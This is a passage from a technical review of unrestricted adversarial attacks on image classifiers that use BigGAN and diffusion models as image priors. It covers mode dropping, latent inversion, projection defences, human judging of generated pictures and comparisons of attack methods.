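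How much this matters depends on how many natural images BigGAN leaves out. A generator can miss whole kinds of image, a failure called mode dropping, even when every picture it makes looks convincing, so looking at BigGAN's pictures one at a time doesn't show how much is missing.

### Training a classifier on BigGAN's pictures

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, replaced every photograph in ImageNet's training set with a BigGAN-deep picture of the same class, then trained a ResNet50 on these pictures. The ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs is the generator's classification accuracy score. If the generator matched the real distribution, training on its pictures should give about the same accuracy as training on photographs.

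The table gives the results at 256 pixels. Top-1 accuracy is how often the classifier's first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is how often the correct class is among its first five guesses.

| Training images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 73.09% | 91.47% |
| BigGAN-deep pictures | 42.65% | 65.92% |
| VQ-VAE-2 pictures | 54.83% | 77.59% |
| Photographs rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 69.90% | 89.46% |

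Training a classifier on BigGAN's pictures instead of photographs reduced its top-1 accuracy by 41.6% and its top-5 accuracy by 27.9%, in relative terms. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) Training on pictures from VQ-VAE-2, a generator that compresses images into codes and learns to produce new codes, gave better accuracy, even though VQ-VAE-2 had a worse Fréchet Inception Distance (38.05, compared with 11.78 for BigGAN-deep).

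A low score could mean that the generated pictures lack variety, or that they contain flaws that mislead a classifier in training. The last row of the table helps separate these explanations because it uses real photographs that VQ-VAE-2 has compressed and rebuilt. These keep nearly all their variety but pick up VQ-VAE-2's flaws, which reduced top-1 accuracy by only 4.4%. Missing variety is therefore probably the larger problem, although BigGAN's flaws could do more harm than VQ-VAE-2's.

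The loss in accuracy varied widely across classes. The classifier trained on BigGAN's images got every validation photograph wrong in four classes: balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula. In six others, including red fox and strawberry, it did slightly better than the classifier trained on photographs. So someone who searches BigGAN's images of spatulas for a classifier's errors and finds none has probably learned very little about how that classifier handles photographs of spatulas.

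### Gaps within a class

*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (Benny, Galanti and colleagues, 2020) computed the Fréchet Inception Distance separately for each of BigGAN's classes. In the worst classes, the pictures did not resemble the class at all. Other classes, such as "digital clock", scored badly because of mode collapse, in which many different latent vectors give nearly the same picture. An attacker who starts 1,000 searches from random latent vectors for "digital clock" may therefore be testing only a few distinct clocks.

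A classifier's accuracy on the generated pictures does not reliably identify these gaps. Benny and colleagues found that "notebook" and "monitor" had some of the lowest accuracies, although their pictures were not among the worst. Their accuracies were low because the two classes are hard to tell apart.

Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN generates dogs much more easily than crowds. Dogs make up a large part of ImageNet, and breeds differ mostly in texture. Crowds are rare in the dataset and depend on large-scale structure. Human faces that are not in a standard position are also difficult, partly because people notice small mistakes in them. These weaknesses limit BigGAN's use for testing how a classifier handles scenes with people.

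"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" also describes class leakage, in which a picture of one class has properties of another. Its example comes from a partly trained model, so it doesn't tell us how often the finished BigGAN does this. Pictures with leakage may have no agreed label, like the hybrids made by mixing class embeddings.

*Understanding Deep Generative Models with Generalized Empirical Likelihoods* (Ravuri, Rey et al., 2023) presents a method for identifying individual photographs that a generator fails to represent. The method gives each real photograph a weight and adjusts the weights as little as possible until the weighted average of the photographs' features matches the average for generated pictures. If the generator never makes swarms of butterflies, for example, photographs of swarms pull the weighted average away from the generated one,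 and their weights fall to zero. In a test on CIFAR-10 that removed up to eight of the ten classes from a simulated generator, the weights identified the missing classes better than two earlier measures did.

The test on BigGAN-deep's monarch butterflies used a version that also reweights the generated pictures. BigGAN represented photographs of swarms and close-ups in which the butterfly fills much of the frame worst. A diffusion model in the same test also had trouble with swarms.

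### Truncation makes the gaps larger

Ravuri and Vinyals repeated their experiment at several truncation settings, and the cleanest, least varied pictures made by far the worst training data.

| Truncation setting | Inception Score | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 339 | 5.11% | 13.24% |
| 0.5 | 316 | 15.66% | 32.88% |
| 1.0 | 215 | 39.07% | 62.97% |
| 1.5 | 109 | 42.65% | 65.92% |
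| 2.0 | 50 | 40.98% | 64.37% |

The best setting, 1.5, probably drew latent numbers from a wider distribution than the Gaussian used to train BigGAN. The Inception Score at this setting was only 109, while Brock and colleagues report 171 without truncation. A footnote in the paper describes the setting as redrawing any latent number outside ±3, but that would hardly change an ordinary draw. Multiplying the latent numbers by 1.5, as TensorFlow's notebook does with its truncation value, would better explain the lower score. If the researchers did this, unusual latent vectors added useful variety even though many of their pictures were worse.

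The weighting test gives a similar result. As the truncation setting fell from 1.0 to 0.2, the number of real images with zero weight rose from 14 to 3,420. BigGAN may miss more than 14 images even at the 1.0 setting, because Ravuri and colleagues compare only about a thousand averages, and an image can be missing without changing any of them much.

Drawing truncated latent vectors, or clipping them during the search, narrows the test in the same way. Clipping may still be worthwhile for realism, but a report of a failed attack should state the limit, because a search within ±0.5 covers much less of the latent space than one within ±2.

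These experiments all measure what BigGAN produces from randomly drawn latent vectors. An optimiser isn't limited to such vectors, so a kind of picture missing from the samples could still be in the generator's range.

### Searching for a photograph's latent vector

Inversion tests the range more directly. Given a photograph $x$, it looks for the latent vector and class embedding that reproduce it:

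$$z^*, c^* = \arg\min_{z,c}\; \mathcal{L}(G(z,c),\, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |z_i| \le 2 \text{ for every } i.$$

Huh, Zhang and colleagues (2020) use this version in *Transforming and Projecting Images into Class-conditional Generative Networks*, with the 256-pixel BigGAN. Their loss $\mathcal{L}$ combines pixel error with LPIPS distance and gives most weight to the area around the main object. They report that a looser limit on $z$ gives closer matches but makes the result harder to edit.

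They first ran an object detector on 10,000 real and generated images and compared where the objects were. The object is usually near the centre in ImageNet's photographs, but a minority have it elsewhere. BigGAN exaggerates this bias and generates few images with off-centre objects. Object sizes show a similar pattern.

Huh and colleagues therefore let the search shift and resize the generated picture to fit the photograph, which reduced the average pixel error by about 12%. The method still failed on photographs that were unusual, complicated, rotated or heavily occluded. They attribute these failures to kinds of image that BigGAN may not have learned to generate, and suggest that letting the search rotate the picture could fix many of the failures.

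Some of the error comes from the search rather than the generator. Ordinary gradient descent gave an average LPIPS distance of 0.41. Alternating gradient steps with sampling around the most promising points reduced it to 0.29 with the same generator and photographs. Wang and Ponce's search had the same weakness, since it missed the exact latent vectors of BigGAN's own pictures.

*Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation* (Pan, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) compares inversion methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs, one from each class. It measures how closely each reconstruction matches its photograph by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels each time the mean squared error falls to a tenth. The last column below is the square root of the reported mean squared error, as a share of the full range of pixel values.

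| How the method matches the photograph | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| A second network predicts the latent vector | 11.39 | 29% |
| Gradient descent on the latent vector | 15.97 | 17% |
| Prediction, then gradient descent | 16.46 | 17% |
| The same, with small changes to early activations | 22.49 | 8% |
| Changing the generator's weights as well | 32.89 | 4% |

An error of 17% is more than ten times the common pixel budget of 4/255, or 1.6%. Inverting a photograph therefore changes it far more than a pixel attack is allowed to, even before any attack is made.

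The last two methods match photographs better because they can produce images outside the original BigGAN's range. *Spatially-Adaptive Multilayer Selection for GAN Inversion and Editing* (2022) also does this for BigGAN-deep by giving different layers their own copies of $z$ and changing some of the activations. Changing the weights goes furthest, since it gives each photograph its own generator. A close match then shows that BigGAN's weights are a good starting point, but not that the original BigGAN could have made the picture.

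To keep the results natural while BigGAN's weights changed, Pan and colleagues compared the discriminator's internal features for the generated and target images. In a test on colouring grey photographs, a ResNet50 correctly classified 56.8% of the results with this loss, 53.9% with a loss based on an ordinary classifier's features, and 49.1% with plain pixel error. The discriminator's realism score isn't used, so its memorisation of training photographs may matter less than it does in a realism penalty.

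These errors affect anyone who wants to attack a classifier with their own photographs. The searches by Song and colleagues and by Dunn and colleagues start from generated pictures, which come with a latent vector and an intended label. An attacker who starts from a photograph has to invert it first, and if the reconstruction is poor, a classifier's error on it is little evidence of whether it would misclassify the photograph. The photographs hardest to invert may also be the most interesting, since classifiers are known to do poorly on unusual poses.

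Patch attacks can use photographs of any scene, including crowds, because BigGAN generates only the patch. But BigGAN still limits which patches the search can find.

### Defences that project images onto the range

Some defences use inversion to protect a classifier. Before classifying an image $x$, they replace it with the closest picture that the generator can make:

$$\hat y = f(G(z^*)), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|^2.$$

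Defense-GAN, published in 2018, tries to remove an adversarial perturbation by reconstructing the image with a generator that, ideally, can reproduce the object but not the perturbation. According to Pan and colleagues, it does well on handwritten digits but fails on complex photographs because the reconstructions are poor.

In their test on the same 1,000 photographs, a ResNet50 classified 74.9% correctly before the attack and 1.4% after it. With Defense-GAN, accuracy fell further, to 0.2%, close to random guessing among 1,000 classes. Its projection had removed what the classifier needed to recognise the object.

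Their own method changes BigGAN's weights and stops before the match is close enough to copy the perturbation. It raised accuracy to 41.3%. Most of this recovery may not depend on BigGAN's training, because a similar method with an untrained network reached 37.5%. The attacker in these tests had no access to the classifier or the defence, which makes defending easier.

Projection has another problem that better inversion would not solve. Suppose an attacker searches the latent space and finds a picture $G(z',y)$ that clearly shows a bus but that the classifier labels "church". The picture is already in the generator's range, so a perfect projection returns it unchanged and the classifier makes the same mistake. Later work defeated defences of this kind.

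### How much to conclude from a failed search

In an invented example, a team wants to know how often a classifier mislabels photographs of buses. They draw 1,000 latent vectors, people confirm that all the resulting BigGAN images show buses, and the classifier labels every one correctly. The team can be fairly confident that the classifier's error rate on BigGAN's buses is below 0.3%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a perfect result.

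Now suppose that 80% of the photographs the classifier will receive resemble BigGAN's buses, and that it does equally well on those. The other 20% show buses that are overturned, half hidden or surrounded by people, which BigGAN doesn't make. The test says nothing about them, so the error rate on all the photographs could be anywhere from zero to

$$0.8 \times 0.3\% + 0.2 \times 100\% \approx 20.2\%.$$

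A million more generated images of buses would reduce the first term to almost zero but leave the second at 20%. The team would learn more from a few hundred real photographs of the missing kinds.

The team then runs an optimiser to look for a serious flaw, and it finds nothing. Before the search, they thought there was a 50% chance that the classifier had such a flaw. They also think that, if it has one, there is a 60% chance that BigGAN can make pictures that reveal it, and a 50% chance that the optimiser finds one of those pictures if they exist. The search would then find a real flaw only 30% of the time, and the chance that the classifier has a flaw after a failed search is

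$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5} \approx 41\%.$$

So the failed search should make them only a little less worried. Even if the optimiser always found any flaw that BigGAN's images could reveal, a failed search would lower the figure only to 29%, because it couldn't rule out flaws that those images don't reveal.

These percentages are guesses, but the team can check some of them by planting flaws, as Casper and colleagues did with trojans. They could train one copy of the classifier to mislabel yellow buses and another to mislabel overturned ones, then run the same search on both. If the search finds the first flaw but misses the second, a failed search on the original classifier is some evidence against colour flaws but almost none against flaws involving unusual positions.

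## Whether the errors found are errors on natural images

A search that does find errors can mislead too, because some of them may not be the classifier's fault. Suppose an attack starts from a BigGAN picture of a bus and ends with a picture that the classifier labels "church". There are four possibilities:

- The attack changed the true class. The picture now shows a church, and the classifier is right.
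- The picture never clearly showed a bus. BigGAN produced a yellow blur with wheels, and no label is correct.
- The picture clearly shows a bus, but the classifier reacted to a flaw that BigGAN left in the pixels and that no camera would produce.
- The picture clearly shows a bus, and the classifier would make the same mistake on a photograph of a similar scene.

Only the last case is an error on natural images. The classifier's output is the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires human judges, further experiments, or both.

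### How people judged BigGAN's pictures

In their 2020 experiments on BigGAN's activations, Dunn and colleagues checked for the first two possibilities. Before the attack, five judges saw each picture, were told its intended class, and chose one of four answers: the picture showed that class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. Judges unfamiliar with the class could search for images of it on the web. A picture stayed in the experiment only if a majority accepted it.

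For each classifier and group of layers, the judges voted on an average of 192 unaltered pictures and rejected 53 of them, or 28%. Before the vote, the researchers had discarded every picture to which the target classifier didn't give the intended label. People would probably reject a larger share of all BigGAN pictures, because the classifier is also more likely to mislabel a picture that people can't recognise.

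The rate also depends on the judges. For one adversarially trained classifier, they rejected 69 of 164 pictures in the experiment on the first six layers, but 43 of 166 in each of the experiments on the middle six and last six. The experiments used slightly different numbers of starting pictures from the same list, so most of this gap probably comes from stricter judging.

Only the judges who had accepted the original picture voted on the altered one, and they saw the two side by side. This makes acceptance more likely, because the most doubtful judges are excluded and the rest have just seen a clearer version. A stricter test would ask new people what the altered picture shows, without showing them the original.

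StyleGAN's pictures did much better: nearly all kept their intended label in the check by Poursaeed and colleagues. But they came from only 12 categories. ImageNet has 1,000, including many that most people can't tell apart, so some of BigGAN's 28% may reflect the judges' difficulty with the categories rather than bad pictures.

### How unchecked labels inflate the results

Suppose an attack starts from 200 BigGAN pictures that the classifier labels as intended, and it fools the classifier on every one. Without human checks, the success rate is 100%. If people would have rejected 28% of the starting pictures, only 144 were valid. In the 2021 tests by Dunn and colleagues, about 80% of coarsely altered pictures kept their class. At that rate, about 115 of the 144 would still show the intended class after the attack, so only about 58% of the 200 reported errors would be genuine.

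Dunn and colleagues avoid this inflation by dropping the invalid starting pictures and counting a change of class as a failed attack. In the example, their success rate would be 115 out of 144, or 80%.

The inflation can be much worse when someone uses random BigGAN pictures to estimate a classifier's ordinary error rate. If 720 of 1,000 pictures are clear and the classifier mislabels 2% of them, it makes about 14 errors. If it also gives half of the other 280 an unintended label, that adds 140 apparent errors. The measured error rate is then 15.4% instead of 2%, and about nine in ten of the apparent errors are really the generator's failures.

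The paper doesn't report how many pictures each classifier mislabelled before the attack. That figure would be hard to interpret without human votes on the same pictures.

Limiting the size of the perturbation is an easier way to guard against changes of class. Dunn and colleagues show that a lower limit leaves fewer pictures whose class has changed, but it also excludes some genuine errors that need a larger perturbation. A limit also doesn't remove pictures that were unclear before the perturbation.

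### Pictures that are unrealistic but unmistakable

Dunn and colleagues argue that a classifier should be right whenever a picture unambiguously shows a certain class, so a mistake on such a picture is a weakness, however artificial the picture looks.

This is a good argument when the question is what the classifier has learned. If BigGAN generates a bus with smeared windows and everybody recognises it as a bus, a classifier that labels it "church" isn't identifying buses the way people do.

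However, a majority of five judges is a weak standard for "unambiguously". If only 60% of people would accept a picture, five randomly chosen judges would still accept it by majority 68% of the time, but unanimously only 8% of the time. The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed required all the judges to agree, which suits this argument better.

The argument fails if the claim is that the error will occur in deployment. If no camera will ever record a bus with BigGAN's smeared windows, the mistake matters in practice only when the same weakness causes errors on real buses. Dunn and colleagues criticise pixel perturbations because most produce images that are very unlikely to occur in deployment, and they say they want to test changes that plausibly could. By that standard, an image should be plausible as well as recognisable, but their judges voted only on whether it was recognisable.

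### Traces that generators leave in their pictures

A convincing picture can still differ from photographs in ways a network can detect. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) describes a detector trained on 400,000 BigGAN pictures and 400,000 ImageNet photographs. Both sets had the same mix of classes, so the detector couldn't separate them by subject. Its average precision on BigGAN pictures was about 100, the score for ranking every generated picture as more likely to be generated than any photograph. It also scored 85.1 on pictures from ProGAN and 82.4 on pictures from StyleGAN, so some of these differences are common to several generators.

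This shows that the traces exist, but not that they affect ImageNet classifiers' predictions. A classifier trained only on photographs has not been trained either to use such traces or to ignore them.

The 2020 experiments on BigGAN's activations partly guard against this problem. Each classifier labelled the unaltered picture correctly, so the traces in that picture were not enough to cause an error. But altering the activations can create new flaws in the picture.

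Real photographs could help settle individual cases. Dunn and colleagues, for example, made a classifier label a BigGAN image of a volcano "goldfish". Someone could test the same classifier on photographs of eruptions under dark skies. If it labels some of them "goldfish", the weakness affects natural images. If it labels them all correctly, the error may depend on fine patterns that BigGAN introduced, or on a combination of features that the photographs lack. Casper and colleagues ran a similar test by pasting a real traffic light beside a bee.

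### Errors on the data manifold

If natural images lie on a thin surface in pixel space, as the manifold hypothesis holds, we can ask whether an adversarial example lies on that surface. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call it an on-manifold adversarial example if it does. For an original image with label $y$, the altered image $\tilde x$ must lie on the surface and satisfy

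$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \;\text{ for every } y' \neq y.$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels, so the second condition means that $y$ is still the most likely true label. To find such examples, they use an encoder to get the latent vector $z$ of a real image, then look for the small change $\zeta$ that most increases the classifier's loss:

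$$\max_{\zeta}\; \mathcal{L}\left(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

The decoder, $\mathrm{dec}$, plays the same role as BigGAN's generator. They train a separate encoder and decoder for each class to help preserve the label.

They first tested the idea on images whose surface they knew exactly. A program made these images by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Ordinary pixel attacks left the surface almost at right angles, and the nearest point on the surface was nearly always the original image. There were also errors on the surface, but they were much harder to find.

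Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, failures on new images from the distribution the classifier is supposed to handle. As evidence, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell, while the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed.

If BigGAN's range matched the surface of natural images, the errors from a latent search would be generalisation errors in this sense. They could still be extremely rare because, as Stutz and colleagues note, such a search finds hard images regardless of how likely they are.

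A more serious objection is that a learned generator only approximates the surface. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples from learned decoders, such as an irregular letter A, were not on the true surface. On photographs of faces, most of the examples were not very realistic, even though the images were only 56 by 48 pixels. BigGAN has a much harder task, and the judges rejected many of its pictures, which shows that those pictures lie outside the intended class's part of the surface.

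Errors in BigGAN's range may be ordinary off-manifold errors. A pixel attack can fool many classifiers by moving an image only slightly off the manifold of natural images. If a BigGAN picture is already further than that from every natural image, a latent search might succeed by selecting pictures whose deviations happen to fool the classifier. Nobody has a complete set of natural images, so this distance can't be measured, but BigGAN's poor reconstructions of photographs suggest that it could be large enough for this to happen.

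### Training on the errors as a test

Training a classifier on the misclassified images and measuring its accuracy on ordinary images is one way to test whether the errors reflect gaps in what it has learned about natural images. Stutz and colleagues found that training on on-manifold examples improved accuracy most clearly on the letters, where they knew the manifold. The benefit shrank on datasets whose manifold was harder to approximate.

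Poursaeed and colleagues found small accuracy gains from training on adversarial pictures made with StyleGAN. A scene classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 88.9% to 89.5%. A classifier that told cars from cats improved from 91.4% to 92.0% on ImageNet photographs, although its training photographs came from another dataset.

Training on examples from Song and colleagues' latent search instead lowered accuracy on ordinary digits, house numbers and faces by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. Poursaeed and colleagues blame poorer image quality, but some of the examples had also changed class, so wrong labels could have contributed.

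This comparison used different datasets for the two methods, and the researchers were promoting their own. Still, the test doesn't require anyone to judge realism by eye, and someone could repeat it with BigGAN's images. A fair version would include a control model trained on the same number of unattacked BigGAN images, since extra generated data could change the accuracy even without an attack.

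### Whether unrestricted attacks look natural to people

Researchers have often claimed, without proper testing, that unrestricted attacks produce natural-looking images. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed this work in *SCOOTER* and found that many papers used no human judges. They consider the studies that did use them, including the one by Song and colleagues, too weak statistically to support the claim.

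They ran a larger study with 346 participants and six attacks on ImageNet photographs. Three attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. The target was a ResNet50 adversarially trained on pixel changes of up to 4/255. Each participant passed tests for colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 adversarial images from one attack. Ratings ranged from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Six further images served as attention checks.

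Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test because a study with too few participants can find no significant difference between two sets of images even when they look different. An attack passes only if the data give strong evidence that the average ratings of real and adversarial images differ by no more than 0.2.

| Attack | Kind | Success against the classifier | Rating of adversarial images | Rating of real images | Gap |
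|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

All six attacks failed. Even AdvPP, the most convincing, had a gap more than five times the limit. AdvPP also made participants less sure about the real photographs, whose average rating fell to 0.59.

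Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with how natural its images look, but six attacks are too few to settle this. In their table, the least successful attack produced the most natural-looking images and the most successful produced the least natural-looking ones, which would fit a trade-off.

Automatic measures gave nearly the opposite ranking. A combined score from eight measures put Natural Color Fool first and AdvPP and ACA last. Part of the disagreement may come from the number of images. One of the measures was a Fréchet distance, which tends to be higher when there are few images, and AdvPP's success rate implies only about 240 adversarial images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. OpenAI's GPT-4o was a better guide but still missed the difficult cases. It rated 95% of Natural Color Fool's images negatively, but only 29% of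 AdvPP's.

The study doesn't show how BigGAN attacks would score, because it tested no GAN attacks and its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example excludes pictures made from scratch. The participants also knew they were looking for modifications, so they were probably more suspicious than people who come across an image by chance. Strong adversarial training may also have forced the attacks to make larger changes. Even so, the results are a good reason not to call BigGAN's adversarial pictures natural until a study of similar size has tested them.

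### Which attackers need natural-looking pictures

Realism matters for security only if an attack would fail when its images look unnatural. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit to a system.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling case found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
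| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise worn past security guards by someone on a banned list |
| Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Spam sent as an image |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

The pirate has to get the match past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will put up with cropping or footage filmed off a television screen, so the changes can be obvious. BigGAN would work poorly here because it can't reproduce a given scene accurately. The spammer's picture has to contain the advertisement but doesn't have to resemble a photograph. The phone thief can show the phone anything, so a realism penalty would only make it harder to find something that works.

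BigGAN's disguised patches best fit an attacker who has to get past guards, because an obviously strange pattern could attract attention. But the guards see the whole scene, so even a realistic image of a crane may look suspicious on a visitor's badge. Gilmer and colleagues add that where guards and a face recognition system both check visitors, an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools both.

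A defender may also use software to detect generated images. If the attacker has to choose a method first, the defender can collect examples and train a detector, and the near-perfect score on BigGAN images suggests this would work well. The defender's advantage shrinks if the attacker can study the detector and add it to the attack's loss. Gilmer and colleagues describe how earlier detection methods failed once attackers took the defender's model into account.

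Dunn and colleagues say their method is meant for safety testing, not security evaluations. In a safety test there may be no attacker and nobody to deceive, so the concern is whether the classifier will encounter similar images in use. A picture that looks odd to people can still reveal a weakness that affects ordinary photographs.

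## Diffusion models as the alternative prior

Diffusion models can replace BigGAN as the image prior. They turn noise into a picture in many small steps, whereas BigGAN does it in one pass through the network. Three of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues showed to people use diffusion models.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Training starts from a photograph $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

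$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

As the step number $t$ rises from 0 to $T$, often 1,000, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0, so $x_T$ is almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$ learns to predict the noise in the picture $x_t$, given the step number and a class or text description $y$.

To make a new image, the model starts from random noise $x_T$, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats. Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the description. They run the network with and without $y$ and use

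$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\right],$$

where a larger $w$ makes the picture follow the description more closely.

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, run the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image and decode the result at the end. The compressed version often has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, compared with 128 in BigGAN-deep's latent vector.

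### Where the attack gradient enters

An attacker can optimise the starting noise, much as Song and colleagues optimised a GAN's latent vector. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, do this to make cat-face patches that hide people from detectors. They optimise the mean and standard deviation of the noise and penalise their distance from a standard Gaussian, using the same divergence as Kotuliak and colleagues. (Their printed formula leaves the mean unsquared, which would reward ever more negative means, so it is probably a misprint.)

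The attacker can also push the image towards the wrong class at each denoising step. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, take an ordinary step to $x_{t-1}$ and then add

$$\sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log f(y_t \mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $y_t$ is the target class, $\sigma_t$ the amount of noise at that step and $s$ the strength of the attack. This avoids computing a gradient back through the whole chain of steps. After finishing an image, they also adjust the starting noise and try again, for up to five rounds of 200 steps on ImageNet.

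An ordinary classifier has not learned to recognise very noisy images, so its gradient is of little use in the early steps. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the classifier the diffusion model's current estimate of the finished image, which it computes by subtracting all the predicted noise at once.

They also attack through the text. If the picture should show a volcano and the target is "goldfish", they mix guidance for "volcano" with guidance for "goldfish and volcano". They aim to add enough of the goldfish to mislead the classifier while people still see a volcano.

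Diffusion attacks can also start from existing pictures. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that DiffAttack runs the denoising process in reverse to find a photograph's noisy version, changes that version, and denoises the result. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) compresses a photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, optimises the compressed version, and decodes it in a single pass without denoising, which makes it closer to a GAN attack.

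### AdvDiff against BigGAN

Dai and colleagues compared their method with Song and colleagues' latent search, using BigGAN as the generator. The table shows the main ImageNet results. The attacks used the target classifier's gradients except in the three transfer rows, where the images were made to fool ResNet50. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classification.

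| | BigGAN | AdvDiff, targeted | AdvDiff, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on ResNet50 | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Success on ResNet50 with adversarial training | 81.5% | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| Success on ResNet50 with DiffPure | 40.1% | 41.6% | 75.2% |
| Transfer to ResNet-152 | 30.8% | 20.5% | 52.0% |
| Transfer to Inception-v3 | 35.3% | 14.9% | 42.7% |
| Transfer to ViT-B, a transformer | 30.1% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
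| FID before and after the attack | 19.3 → 25.4 | 12.3 → 16.2 | 12.3 → 22.8 |
| Inception Score before and after | 250 → 129 | 386 → 344 | 386 → 221 |
| Seconds per image | 11.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |

AdvDiff's images have a better Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) than BigGAN's, mostly because its generator was already better before the attack. The attack raised the FID by just under a third for both BigGAN and targeted AdvDiff. The Inception Score fell much further for BigGAN, but this score depends on an Inception classifier, which BigGAN's images fooled more than twice as often as AdvDiff's. Dai and colleagues note that transfer strongly affects the score.

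The BigGAN baseline may also have been weak. Dai and colleagues give detailed settings for their own method but describe no tuning of the BigGAN search. Even before the attack, their BigGAN images had an FID of 19.3, whereas Brock and colleagues report 8.1 for the 256-pixel BigGAN-deep at a similar Inception Score. Computing the FID from fewer images or using a different version of BigGAN could explain some of the gap.

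A small study on handwritten digits also casts doubt on the GAN baseline. Twenty people judged whether the images' labels had changed, and said they had in 425 of 1,000 judgements for the GAN and 102 for AdvDiff. Song and colleagues had found that most people gave the intended label to about 85% of their digits. The two studies used different classifiers and questions, but the gap between their GAN results is large enough to suggest that the baseline was a poor version of Song and colleagues' search. No similar study checked the ImageNet labels.

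The running times are also hard to interpret. The table shows AdvDiff running faster than the BigGAN search, but the paper's discussion of limitations describes diffusion as slower than GAN-based attacks. BigGAN's time depends on the number of search steps, which the paper does not give. Collins and colleagues report about 103 seconds per image on a fast graphics card.

The transfer results in the supplement probably contain at least one copying error. BigGAN's success rates on three classifiers are 18.4%, 22.1% and 16.8%, and the same three figures appear for three other classifiers.

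### Pixel attacks in disguise

AdvDiff may look good partly because it changes images very little. Collins and colleagues compared images generated with and without this kind of guidance and found differences so small that they amount to ordinary pixel perturbations. They attribute this to the diffusion model keeping the image close to natural ones while the classifier's gradient pushes it into the nearest region that the classifier gets wrong, which is usually only a tiny change away.

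Dai and colleagues' own figures fit this account. AdvDiff's average LPIPS distance is 0.03, compared with 0.50 for BigGAN, and its targeted images transfer poorly to other classifiers, as pixel perturbations often do. If Collins and colleagues are right, the diffusion model makes the image realistic but contributes little to the misclassification.

To weaken such perturbations, Collins and colleagues average the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image. When they also added the mixed text guidance, their untargeted images made against ResNet50 fooled it 99.3% of the time. The same images fooled eight other classifiers 45.3% to 72.1% of the time, compared with 29.7% to 44.3% for AdvDiff-style untargeted guidance.

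Some of these successes probably occurred because Stable Diffusion didn't clearly show the intended class. With targeted AdvDiff-style guidance, between 26% and 40% of the images fooled each classifier that was not under attack, and the rate hardly depended on which classifier was attacked. If the attack caused these errors, the rate would probably vary more, whereas unclear pictures could produce a steady rate of about a third. The average error of 5.7% on unattacked images can't rule this out, because those images were photographs rather than Stable Diffusion's pictures.

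Collins and colleagues acknowledge that image artefacts inflated the success rate in at least one case. When they aimed for random target classes on ViT-H, a large transformer, 98.5% of the images succeeded, but the FID was 88.0, compared with 53.9 for the untargeted attack.

### Diffusion patches against BigGAN patches

Lin and colleagues compared patches made by a diffusion model with the BigGAN patches that Hu and colleagues made to hide people from detectors. Lin's method starts from a generated picture, adds noise up to about halfway through the diffusion process, and removes it in only three denoising steps. The gradient passes back through those steps to update the picture. Adding much less noise produced patches that resembled those from earlier latent searches, while adding much more made the gradient nearly vanish.

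The table gives the detectors' mAP, where lower again means a stronger attack. Each diffusion patch was optimised for the detector in its row, as were Hu and colleagues' patches.

| Detector | BigGAN patch | Diffusion patch | People who found the diffusion patch more natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.1% | 11.6% | 85.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.9% | 28.5% | 92.1% |
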